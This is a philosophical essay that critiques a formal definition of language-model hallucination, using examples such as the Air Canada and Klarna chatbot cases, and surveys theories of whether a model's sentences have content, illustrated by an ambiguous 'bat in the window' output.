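Random sampling causes a further problem. A relation records which outputs are possible but not how likely they are, so *M* has to include the propositions from every output the model could produce. If a model answers "Light" 999 times in 1,000 and "Soil" once, it is unsound for Alice's question even when she gets a good answer. A typical model also gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, almost any string is a possible output and the model is sound for hardly any question. This is hard to reconcile with the remark by Floridi and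 colleagues that the set of situations where models are sound is typically large. They suggest replacing the relations with probability distributions. We could then say that 0.1% of the probability falls on an unsupported proposition, which is more useful than just calling the model unsound. The examples from here on consider one output at a time.

Different people can also type the same prompt. Suppose a biochemist and a gardener both ask "What do plants take in?" The biochemist's books support light, CO₂ and water, and the gardener's support light, water and minerals. The model receives only the prompt, so only the answers in both sets, light and water, are safe. If the sets had nothing in common, the only safe choice would be to output nothing. Floridi and colleagues express this with the right Kan extension, a construction from category theory that here amounts to the intersection of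 the human sets for everyone who might have typed the prompt. They prove that a model whose propositions stay inside this intersection is sound, and that the converse holds if each situation leads to a different prompt.

### Unsupported and false

In the example with four worlds, "Light is an input" (*L*) is {*w1*, *w2*}, "Soil is an input" (*S*) is {*w1*, *w3*}, and *w2* is actual. Suppose Alice's only textbook is right about light and wrong about soil, so that *B* = {*L*, *S*}.

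| Output | Proposition | In *B*? | True at *w2*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | {*w1*, *w2*} | yes | yes |
| *S* | {*w1*, *w3*} | yes | no |
| not *S* | {*w2*, *w4*} | no | yes |
| not *L* | {*w3*, *w4*} | no | no |

Floridi and colleagues accept that a model is sound if it repeats the textbook's mistake and hallucinates if it corrects the mistake. They call *B* the "ground truth", which is an unfortunate name, since they also allow that the texts may contain untruths and that a reader may draw contradictory propositions from them.

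Their example of a true hallucination involves a customer-service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company. A user asked how to write some Python code, and the chatbot answered correctly. The company's support documents contain nothing about Python, so the answer is not in *B*. Floridi and colleagues consider this the same structural failure as inventing a fact. The chatbot did fail to keep to the documents, but many people would hesitate to call working code a hallucination. It is also odd to count code and advice such as "use a list comprehension" as propositions, because advice can be good or bad without being true or false.

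Floridi and colleagues don't always keep to their definition. When they argue that hallucinations are inevitable, they describe them as outputs that yield "untrue or meaningless" propositions. But *S* in the table is untrue and, by their definition, not a hallucination, and a meaningless string yields no proposition. The slip affects their argument for inevitability, which is that a model with no access to the world can't separate true statements from merely plausible ones. If that is right, we have reason to expect falsehoods, but the definition leaves open whether a model can keep to what its texts support. The diagram allows *M* ⊆ *B* to hold in every situation. The definition also applies equally well to people, since a student who answers "soil" from memory fails in exactly the way the model does.

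### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same site where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt flew, applied, and got no refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

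Floridi and colleagues use the case as their example of a factual hallucination, but they reverse the labels. They put "refund after flight" in *B* as the airline's real, restrictive policy, and give "refund before flight" as the chatbot's invention. In fact, the airline's page ruled out claims after the flight, and the chatbot's reply allowed them. Swapping the labels corrects the example without changing the result, because the proposition in the reply is still not in the set that a reader would draw from the policy page.

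It is harder to decide which texts belong in that set. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee wrote the reply in advance and a program merely selected it, someone who consulted the whole website, including the chatbot's replies, would have drawn both propositions from it, and the reply would have been supported. To call the reply a hallucination, we first have to decide that the policy page has more authority than the chatbot. The tribunal did not expect customers to assume this, and found no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

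The tribunal asked whether the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so it didn't need to settle which text was the benchmark. Whether the reply was true depended on what the airline would actually allow, and the airline did not allow claims after travel.

### Two meanings of "entailment"

Floridi and colleagues call their success condition entailment. In an appendix, they stipulate that one relation entails another if the first is a subset of the second. They can define the word this way, but entailment between propositions runs in the opposite direction. When *M* is a subset of *B*, the propositions in *B* together entail those in *M*, but the propositions in *M* need not entail those in *B*. For example, "Light and CO₂" does not entail that water is an input.

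The difference leads to wrong verdicts. Suppose the textbook's only claim is that light is an input, so that *B* = {*L*}, and the output is "Light or soil is an input". That proposition is {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*}. It includes every world in *L*, so *L* entails it, and it is true at *w2*. But it is a different set from *L*, so it isn't in *B*, and the condition counts the output as a hallucination. "Light or soil" is a strange answer, since it suggests that the writer doesn't know which, but the same problem arises with ordinary summaries. If a notice gives Tuesday as the day a bridge closed, and a model outputs "The bridge closed this week", the condition counts that as a hallucination too. Summaries leave out detail on purpose, so many good ones would be counted as hallucinations.

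The obvious repair is to add to *B* everything its members entail, which logicians call closing the set under entailment. Four worlds give 16 propositions, and *L* entails four of them: *L* itself, "*L* or *S*", "*L* or not *S*", and the proposition that holds in every world. The closed set contains all four, so "Light or soil is an input" is now supported. The result for the photosynthesis example doesn't change, because light, CO₂ and water don't entail anything about soil.

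We also have to decide whether to count propositions that members of *B* entail only jointly. Suppose one book supports *L* and another supports "not *S*". Neither proposition alone entails "*L* and not *S*", which is {*w2*}, but together they do, because *w2* is the only world where both hold. It is useful for a model to combine two sources to reach a conclusion found in neither, which is a reason to count joint entailments.

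But joint entailment doesn't work when the sources disagree. If one book supports *S* and another "not *S*", no world is in both sets. The empty set is a subset of every set, so together the books entail all 16 propositions, and no output could be a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues can't dismiss this case, because they explicitly allow the human set to be inconsistent. Closing the set for each book separately avoids the problem. Each book then supports four propositions, one of which they share, so together they support seven of the 16, not including "not *L*". But we lose the conclusions that need both books, and a single book that contradicts itself would still support everything if we counted its joint entailments.

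Closing the set also adds every necessary truth, since a proposition that is true in all worlds follows from anything. This defeats the purpose of the Klarna example, because if a user asked Klarna's chatbot whether 91 is prime, the answer "No, it is 7 times 13" would count as supported by the company's refund policy.

Dretske's definition of information handles this last problem better. Dretske points out that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a circle or a square. Likewise, a source that carries *L* also carries "*L* or *S*", provided the receiver was not already certain of "*L* or *S*". But no signal carries a necessary truth, because a necessary truth already had probability 1 before the signal arrived. We could similarly close *B* under entailment but exclude whatever was certain beforehand.

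Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's definition commits him to closing both information and knowledge under known entailment, although Dretske denied that knowledge is closed in this way. The denial mattered to him because he thought closure led to scepticism. The restriction to known entailments is attractive for grading a model's output because it would admit the consequences Alice could recognise and exclude those that only a long proof could reveal. How much she could recognise depends on how idealised the person at the start of the human route is, which Floridi and colleagues don't specify.

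With those limits, closing the human set seems worth doing, because a definition that treats a cautious paraphrase of a source the same as an invented refund policy is too strict to use.

### Agreement on a single world

Floridi and colleagues also define a stricter kind of success, in which both routes lead to the same single world. They "expect" the model to be sound as well whenever this happens, but they don't prove it. Whether it's true depends on how we get from a set of propositions to worlds, which we can do in two natural ways.

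One way to combine the propositions in a set is to take their intersection, the worlds where they all hold. Let *B* = {*L*, not *S*}, and suppose the output expresses the single proposition "*L* and not *S*".

- The intersection for the human route is {*w1*, *w2*} ∩ {*w2*, *w4*} = {*w2*}.
- The model route has only one proposition, so its intersection is {*w2*}.
- The proposition {*w2*} is not a member of *B*, so the model is unsound.

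Both routes lead to the same world, yet the output is a hallucination, so the expected result is false on this reading. It becomes true if we close *B* under joint entailment. When both routes lead to *w2*, every proposition in *M* holds at *w2*. Since *w2* is the only world where all of *B* holds, *B* entails each of those propositions, so the closed set contains them.

The other way is to take the union, the worlds where at least one proposition in the set holds. Joining relations in Rel produces this union if the map to worlds pairs each proposition with every world in it. The expected result then holds, provided we exclude contradictions. For a union to contain only *w2*, each proposition in the set must be either {*w2*} or the empty set, so *M* and *B* can differ only over whether they include a contradiction. If *M* includes one and *B* doesn't, the model is unsound.

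But it holds only because almost nothing satisfies the condition. "Light is an input" is true in two worlds, so any set that includes it has a union with at least two members. On this reading, no ordinary answer leads to a single world. Adding information can even undo a single-world result. {*w2*} alone gives a single world, but adding the true proposition *L* adds *w1* to the union.

The choice between the readings is hard because *M* is used in two ways. In the photosynthesis example, *M* lists things that the output asserts together, so the intersection is right. When an output is ambiguous, *M* lists things that it might mean, and the union contains the worlds that fit at least one of those meanings. We can't tell from the set alone which kind of list it is. Choosing the union for joint assertions can make a partly false output count as information, which Floridi and colleagues define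 as content compatible with the actual world. Suppose an output asserts both *L* and *S*, and the actual world is *w2*, where *S* is false. The union, {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*}, includes *w2*, so the output would count as information. The intersection, {*w1*}, correctly excludes *w2*.

Floridi and colleagues also offer a proof that some outputs amount to knowledge. They assume that the two routes agree on a single world and that Alice's experience has ruled out every world but the actual one. The proof also requires these to be the same world, which they don't state. Suppose the textbook and the model both yield "*S* and not *L*", which is {*w3*}, while Alice's experience leaves only *w2*. Both stated assumptions hold, but the output is false, so it can't be knowledge. Adding the missing assumption makes the proof valid, but the result is then of little interest. If Alice's experience has already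 narrowed the possibilities to one, she has no reason to ask, and by Dretske's definition the output can't give her any information.

### Silence

Floridi and colleagues treat a refusal to answer as an empty set of propositions. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal is always sound. They present this as a strength, since a model should be able to decline when it lacks support for an answer. But they also describe soundness in every situation as complete soundness and "reliable alignment" with how people find things out, and a model that never answered anything would meet that standard. The condition needs a second measure, such as the share of *B* that the output covers, which is two thirds for "Light and CO₂" and zero for a refusal.

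Silence is also rare in practice, because most refusals are sentences, and a sentence such as "I only handle Klarna services" expresses a proposition. In the Klarna case, Floridi and colleagues suggest that the human set is "arguably the empty set, or a refusal". A polite refusal is sound if *B* contains the proposition that the chatbot handles only Klarna's services, but it is a hallucination if *B* is empty. The chatbot could then avoid hallucinating only by returning no text.

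Gibberish, however, satisfies the condition, because a reader can draw no proposition from a string of random letters and *M* is therefore empty. A model that answered every question with "Shall I continue?" would also be sound, because a question has no truth value. The condition is best understood as a test for false beliefs that someone might form from an output, and it does not measure usefulness.

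### What the four cited authors held

Floridi and colleagues support their use of propositions by citing Montague and Dretske on the mapping from language to content, and Tarski and Quine on the danger of disquotational confusions, though not all four would have accepted the diagram.

Montague's theory fits the diagram well, since his meanings yield functions from worlds to truth values, which amount to the sets of worlds in Pred(*W*). He also connected ambiguous strings to their readings by a relation, as the diagram does. His meanings take a context of use as well as a world, so his theory supplies the context that the interpretation arrow lacks.

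Tarski insisted on the difference between a sentence and its name, so he is a reasonable authority to cite against confusing the two. But he applied "true" to sentences, and his definition uses no possible worlds. Floridi and colleagues also say they assume a correspondence theory of truth "à la Tarski", although Tarski found the usual statements of that theory too imprecise to serve as a definition. The label has some basis, because he thought his own definition captured Aristotle's version of the idea. Defining truth for propositions by *w\** ∈ *P* departs from his practice but doesn't contradict him, since he left room for others to extend his notion of truth beyond sentences.

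The most awkward citation is of Quine's *Philosophy of Logic*, where, as David notes, Quine applies truth to sentences because he thinks there are no propositions. Floridi and colleagues could point out that sets of worlds meet one of Quine's demands, since two sets are the same exactly when they have the same members. But we would still need to know which set a given string expresses, and Quine thought there was often no fact about that. He was also dismissive of the objective notion of possibility on which the worlds depend.

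Dretske's 1981 book is mainly about the information that signals carry, which has to be true, whereas half the propositions in the four-world table above are false. In *Epistemology and Information*, he gives an example close to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's. A computer stores "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" in the same way, and both sentences have a meaning, but only the first can be information. Dretske would therefore be a better authority for their definition of information as truthful content than for the mapping from strings to propositions. He would support even that definition only in part, because he requires a lawful connection with the facts and they don't.

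Much of the analysis holds despite the mismatch. Tarski and Quine could both accept that we must interpret "Paris" before we can call it true or false, though they would expand it to a full sentence without then assigning it a set of worlds. They could then ask whether the available texts support the sentence and, separately, whether it is true. Whether we use sentences or sets of worlds, the example of the textbook that is wrong about soil shows that a model can repeat a falsehood the texts support or output a truth they don't support.

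A follower of Quine can't adopt set inclusion as a test for soundness. If *M* and *B* contained sentences, "CO₂ is an input" would fail to match "Plants use carbon dioxide for photosynthesis", and the model would count as unsound because of its wording. Using sets of propositions avoids this, since sentences with the same content count as one item. But this assumes a standard for sameness of content, which Quine believed we don't have.

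## What gives a model's sentence its content

Nora manages a school that has a baseball team and a colony of bats in the roof. She asks a chatbot whether anything needs attention, and it outputs "A bat is stuck in the window". This could express the proposition that a flying mammal is stuck there or the proposition that a piece of sports equipment is. If only a baseball bat is stuck there, the output is true on the equipment reading and false on the animal reading, so it has no truth value until something settles which proposition it expresses.

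Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing settles what a sentence means when a model produces it, and that the output therefore means nothing. Other philosophers say the content comes from the reader, the history of the words, or the model's internal states. Their dispute belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives an expression its meaning. Researchers also disagree on the related question of whether models understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. But a sentence might have content even if the program that produced it understands nothing.

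### The reader's part

Floridi and colleagues leave the choice to Nora, because the user takes the last step in their diagram. They argue that people connect words with things through perception and action, through reliable information channels like those Dretske described, and by belonging to a community whose members must give reasons for what they assert. A model does none of this. It takes in words as if they were inside quotation marks and rearranges them without removing the marks. Nora removes them when she takes the output to be about her window.

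Nora can misread the output, so her interpretation cannot be all that gives it content. If her English were shaky and she thought "bat" meant a squirrel, she would be wrong, and a dictionary would show it. English narrows the possible contents to a few, and the reader chooses only among those. Floridi and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that outputs may be grounded, though not by the model, because the people who wrote the training text had already connected the words with the world. If that connection survives training, an output has some content before anyone reads it, and the reader only has to settle what is left open.

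Stevan Harnad, who formulated the symbol grounding problem in 1990, replied to them in December 2025 that the arrow they use for human experience leaves out too much. He argues that grounding requires the ability to do things with what the words refer to, not just to receive inputs and name them. He therefore distinguishes two versions of the Turing Test. The verbal version requires a system to use words as well as a normal person does. The robotic version also requires it to match what a normal person can do with the things the words are about.

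A child who learns by trial and error to tell bats from birds, and to act on the difference, has grounded "bat" directly. Once a person has grounded enough words this way, they can ground the rest from definitions. Harnad cites research on dictionaries suggesting that as few as 1,000 words may be enough. A model has no grounded words to start from, so definitions can't ground anything for it. Harnad accuses models of cheating because they pass the verbal test by drawing on nearly everything people have written.

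Harnad adds that a learner with some grounding can still learn from a source that has none. If Nora had never heard of bats, she could learn the word from a model's description of them as furry mammals that fly, provided she had already grounded "furry", "mammal" and "fly". She could learn it from a dictionary in the same way. But she would learn the right meaning from the model only if "furry" in its output means what it means in her English. His account is best taken as a theory of what the model lacks. It doesn't show that the model's sentences lack content, just as it doesn't show that a dictionary's definitions do.

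### The history of the word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can keep its reference when someone who knows almost nothing about the subject uses it. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the claim to a friend. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

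Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone. This view is externalism about reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen take from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's sentence. If a model that learned from Luke's article outputs the sentence, its "Peano" also refers to Peano, provided the model counts as part of the community.

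They think appearances suggest that it does, since models converse in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved it. They support the view with a thought experiment. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen connected to his brain, and has somehow learned to use it well. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. Harnad would apparently have to deny this, since Izzy has never sorted or handled anything, but the denial is hard to believe when Izzy can send the message "Get me out of here!"

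The history of the word's use rules out squirrels as what Nora's sentence is about. But that history leads back equally to animals and to sports equipment, because English speakers have used the same three letters for both. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's reference may be quite indeterminate, since its training text comes from many communities, and add that human reference has the same problem to a lesser degree.

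Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, but every encounter with H₂O in the history of the word was also an encounter with oxygen. Similarly, the encounters with bats that shaped the word "bat" were also encounters with wings, so something besides history must explain why the word doesn't refer to wings. Ostertag points out that Kripke required, in addition to a causal chain, that each person who receives a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a weak version of this requirement, on which the intention can be as implicit as a young child's, and leave open whether a model could meet it.

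The oxygen example shows that people's attitudes originally helped to fix what "water" refers to, but not that the attitudes of everyone who later uses the word must help to fix it again. Kripke's requirement does imply something like this, but he motivated it with the case of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, where a new intention breaks the chain. If a model has no intentions, it can't break the chain in that way, so one could just as well conclude that the old reference continues by default.

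### Joining an existing language

Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that philosophers have often judged models by the wrong kind of theory. Theories like Dretske's explain how a mental state gets its content without a language to draw on. A speaker of English already has a language, so using one of its words meaningfully may require much less. Grindrod instead tries out two theories designed for language.

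Gareth Evans held that a body of information about a named thing circulates in a community. Producers can recognise the thing and add to the information, while consumers only take it up. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet they all refer to Aristotle. Grindrod proposes that models are consumers of all their words. As evidence that models have taken up the information, he cites tests in which early models such as GPT-2 showed promise at sorting names into people, places and organisations without special training for the task.

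Ruth Millikan's theory explains words by why people keep copying them. Speakers go on using "bat" for the animal because this helps them and their hearers, and the declarative form survives because it tends to produce true beliefs. A particular use of a word belongs to this lineage if the word's usefulness is part of the reason it appeared, which isn't true of the ants' trail. Grindrod thinks a model's output meets this condition, because training makes the model sensitive to what leads people to use a word. He contrasts this with a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. But the difference is one of degree, since even a bigram model produces "a bat" only because people have found the phrase useful.

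Millikan's theory could be used to decide between the readings of Nora's sentence. "Bat" has two lineages, and if uses of the word for the animal explain this output, the output is about an animal, whatever Nora thinks. Evans relied on speakers' intentions to decide between two practices that share a name, so Grindrod needs a replacement for those intentions. One candidate is Eliot Michaelson's "futurism", on which later events can determine what a word referred to. If the next sentence were "It probably came down from the roof to feed", "bat" would have referred to an animal all along.

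This has the odd consequence that, when a program samples its words at random, its first sentence could mean different things in two runs that were identical up to the full stop. One run might go on to mention wings, and the other a broken pane and a missing ball. If the output ends at "window", the only later event may be Nora's response, so the reader would again choose the meaning.

### Roles and functions inside the model

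Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for meaning inside the model. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. It can use "coconut" correctly in a sentence but can't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that knowing what a word refers to is only part of knowing its meaning, and often an unimportant part. People would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that sprouted wings and flew the letter to its destination, so they can't have learned the concept as a list of things. They know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

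A model can learn relations of this kind from text. "Bat" has one set of relations to wings, caves and dusk, and another to pitchers and home runs. If the state that led to Nora's output was connected mainly with the first set, the output is about an animal. This account therefore lets us choose between readings that we can't distinguish by the word's history.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role. That is plausible for "justice", but Nora's sentence is true only if a certain kind of thing is in her window. Relations among "bat", "wing" and "cave" don't determine which possible worlds make her sentence true unless some of those words already apply to things. Piantadosi and Hill say that a person can work out a word's reference from the right relations. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment counts against this. On a planet where a different liquid fills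 the rivers, people relate "water" to rain, rivers and thirst just as English speakers do, but their word refers to the other liquid. The two approaches can still be combined if a word's internal role selects one of its senses and its history in the community determines what that sense refers to.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) explain a model's language by inferences, such as the one from "A bat is stuck" to "An animal is stuck", rather than by representation of the world. They also propose a consensus theory of truth. On a simple reading, this theory would make the output true if enough people agreed with it, even if they were all wrong about what is in the window, so it would be of little help to Nora.

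Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain reference by the model's own states, using a theory that descends from Dretske's. On this theory, a state refers to bats if it carries information about them, perhaps through a long chain of human texts, and if training kept the state because carrying that information helped. Their clearest example is fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots more helpful and accurate. If fine-tuning keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers about bats, the state has the function of tracking bats. They suggest more tentatively that training to predict text may be enough to give states this kind of function in narrow domains such as board games.

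Responding to a 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, Grindrod objected that fine-tuning was a marginal step. Models like GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it, so Grindrod thought it would be odd if content depended on it. The objection is weaker now, since Coelho Mollo and Millière describe fine-tuning as increasingly central to what models can do. It was also doubtful from the start, because on their theory a function depends on what training selects for, not on how much of the training selects for it.

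They raise a more serious difficulty themselves. Training is so unlike a human life that a model's states may track features of the world that match no human concept. If so, the state behind Nora's output might not be about either kind of bat. The output would still be an English sentence, and someone who wanted to know what it meant would do better to consult English usage than the state.

### The case for meaninglessness

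Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has four premises:

1. "A bat is stuck in the window" can express at least two propositions in English, and countless others in other possible languages.
2. When someone or something produces the string, it has a literal meaning only if something determines which interpretation is correct.
3. Only the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produced it can determine this.
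4. Language models don't have those attitudes.

It follows that a model's output has no literal meaning. The argument is valid, and most of the dispute is about the third and fourth premises.

In support of the third, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said to be false, which means that her intention outweighed the interpretation obvious to everyone else. They extend the point to sentences that seem unambiguous. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car in Britain, so even here the speaker's intention has to settle which variety of English is in use.

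They require only that Sita have an implicit intention, which she can have without thinking about conventions or meanings. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts explaining, as part of what she believes, why she spoke.

Sita's case shows that an intention can settle the meaning when there is one. It leaves open whether something else could settle it when there isn't, and two of their own examples suggest that something could. In one, Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker means, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They agree that the original speaker's intention fixes the content of her report. They think people rarely use ambiguous words like this, but chatbots that summarise messages do it all the time. If the school's caretaker wrote to say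 that a bat was stuck, and Nora's chatbot passed this on, the caretaker's intention could fix the content of the chatbot's sentence in the same way.

They could reply that Sita at least intends to defer to the speaker, and a chatbot doesn't. But they also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, although the photocopier intends nothing. A model that repeats the caretaker's sentence word for word seems to be in the same position as the photocopier, so the conclusion can't hold for every output. It might still hold for sentences that a model composes. The difficult cases are paraphrases, where the model has changed the words but may have kept the message.

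### One token, one vector

The fourth premise rests partly on a claim about how models represent words. A program called a tokeniser gives each token a fixed number, and the model turns that number into a vector, a list of numbers it can calculate with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. If so, the model has nothing like Sita's two concepts.

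A word has the same vector in all its uses when it enters the model's first layer, but later layers compute vectors that depend on the surrounding words. Grindrod explains that older systems such as Word2vec gave "bank" one vector for both rivers and money. A transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, giving more weight to words that score higher in a comparison with the original.

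A toy model with two numbers per word shows how this separates the senses. The first number stands for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "baseball" as (0, 2) and "cave" as (2, 0). To compare two words, the model multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the results.

- "Bat" compared with itself scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.
- "Bat" compared with "baseball" scores 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.
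- The scores are equal, so each word gets half the weight, and the new vector for "bat" is the average of (1, 1) and (0, 2), which is (0.5, 1.5).
- If the other word is "cave", the scores are again equal, and the new vector is (1.5, 0.5).

The same token now has two vectors, one closer to sport and the other closer to animals. Real models use far more numbers, adjust the vectors in learned ways before comparing them, and repeat the process through many layers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) also use "bat" as an example in *Understanding Large Language Models*, writing that its vector may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

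The program computes each new token from the text before it, so strictly the vector for "bat" can't explain why the model produced "bat". But the vectors for that earlier text also depend on context. If Nora had just asked about noises in the roof, they would probably relate more to animals, and if she had asked about the baseball practice, more to sport. Either set of vectors could lead the model to output "bat", much as two different concepts can lead to the same word in Sita's case.

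Other parts of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case still stand. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for it to encode that its vectors stand for words at all, let alone for bats. They add that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention they had would be to predict the next one. But a system trained for one task may have to learn other things in order to do it. Piantadosi and Hill mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never been given one.

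They also imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers' texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. This is a good objection to the view that internal roles alone fix reference. Externalists can accept it, because they already believe that two speakers can be internally alike and refer to different things.

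Their last contrast between models and people concerns randomness. Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express what she believes. A model samples from tokens that can lead to incompatible claims, so the same question might produce "A bat is stuck in the window" once and "A kite is stuck in the window" the next time. That is some evidence that neither output expresses a settled message. But an operator can set the randomness to zero, and it would be strange if that gave the outputs a meaning.

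The fact that each token has one number doesn't establish the fourth premise, because a model can have different internal states for the two uses of "bat". Whether such a state could amount to an intention to talk about animals depends on what intentions are, and the tokeniser has no bearing on that.

### Learning from meaningless strings

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which is puzzling if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers treat an output as if a competent speaker of English had produced it. They call the meaning a reader assigns this way "ersatz meaning". Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly" will naturally take "bat" to refer to the animal. That reading answers the question and is likely to teach the reader something, while taking "bat" to refer to sports equipment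 would make the output absurd. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the sports equipment reading would be a bad bet but, strictly speaking, not a misunderstanding.

This is a sensible description of what readers do, but it doesn't explain why the pretence works so well. A reader can learn a lot about bats by treating a chatbot's output as English, but would learn almost nothing about them by treating ants' trails that way. The obvious explanation is that people wrote the training text in English about the world, and training preserved much of what they wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that training preserved useful patterns but deny that it preserved meaning. However, the patterns are useful to Nora only because they produce sentences that are usually true when she reads them as English. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, their claim that the outputs are literally meaningless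 makes little difference to how anyone should read them.

They acknowledge that their view leaves open how people gain knowledge from outputs that nobody asserts. If an output is not an assertion, it isn't testimony, and trusting it can't be justified the way trusting a witness is. Trusting it might be more like trusting a fuel gauge, where the justification depends on how reliable the gauge is.

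### Cameras, tools and robots

Many systems in 2026 do more than process text. Suppose Nora's chatbot receives an image from a camera pointed at the window, or is part of a robot that learned to handle objects. The accounts differ on whether this changes what gives the chatbot's sentences their content.

| Account | A camera image of the window | Learning by acting on things |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | One more representation for the model to process | No grounding, because robots also process representations |
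| Harnad | Not enough, because grounding requires action | Necessary, and the robot would have to match a normal person's abilities |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Not needed for reference | Not needed for reference |
| Grindrod | Could make the model a producer in Evans's sense, if it can recognise bats | The same |
| Piantadosi and Hill | A richer role for "bat" | A richer role still |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No new reference from the camera alone | Reference, if training selects states because they help actions succeed |
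| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Answers the complaint that the model has only text, but not their objections to how it works | The same |

Floridi and colleagues argue that a camera image is not contact with the world, because it is a file that people's devices have produced. But an eye also turns light into signals for the brain to process, so they have to explain the difference. They appeal to the rich experience that people have and machines lack. Their test for grounding therefore seems to depend on whether a system is conscious, which is at least as hard to find out as whether it has grounding. They allow that philosophers may still dispute whether a future machine with better senses and movement could have grounding.

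They also treat results from a search tool as just more content, and so miss what those results can add to the test sentence. Training text might give "window" its usual meaning, but it can't determine which window "the window" refers to, because it was written before last night's accident. If the chatbot looks up the caretaker's log and finds "baseball bat through the sports hall window", its output depends on a report by someone who saw the damage. That report can settle which window and which kind of bat the sentence is about. On any account that lets a word's source contribute to its content, the search tool has then supplied content that training could not.

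Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a machine that carries out its commands gives the model no new powers of reference. They contrast this with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, the positions of the robot's body and records of its movements. If such a robot learned both to free trapped animals and to pull objects out of broken windows, its training would have to distinguish bats that are animals from bats used in sport, because confusing them would lead to failure. The difference between its states would then depend on bats and not just on text about them. This is the clearest case for content on their theory, and it goes some way towards what Harnad demands. They admit that when a system combines a model with memory, tools and a planning program, it is less clear whether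 the model, the planner or the whole system has the content.

### Whether one reading is correct, and who answers for it

Suppose Nora reads the output, calls a wildlife rescue service, and then finds the baseball bat. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, she did not misread the output, because it had no correct reading. If internal states or lineages fix the content, it may have had a correct reading, and she may have missed it. If only the word's history in the community matters, the output had only two possible readings, and neither was uniquely correct.

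The views also disagree about the role of follow-up answers. Suppose Nora types "Which kind of bat do you mean?" and the chatbot outputs "A baseball bat". According to futurism, this answer may settle what the first sentence meant. If internal states fix the content, the answer is evidence about an earlier state and could be wrong. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is another string for Nora to interpret, though a more useful one because it leaves her less to choose.

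Anyone who applies Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination to ambiguous text has to first decide whether to count all the readings or only one. Suppose the caretaker's log supports only the equipment reading. If the output expresses that reading alone, the model is sound. If the output counts as expressing every reading a user might find in it, it also expresses the animal reading, which the log doesn't support. The output is then a hallucination even if Nora understood it correctly.

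Floridi and colleagues hold that designers, operators and users are responsible for a system's outputs, and that the system never is. This view leaves open how responsibility should be divided among them. Nora knows about the bat colony in the roof and could have asked before phoning anyone. The company that runs the chatbot could have made it ask which kind of bat a message was about, or write "baseball bat" whenever that phrase appeared in its sources.

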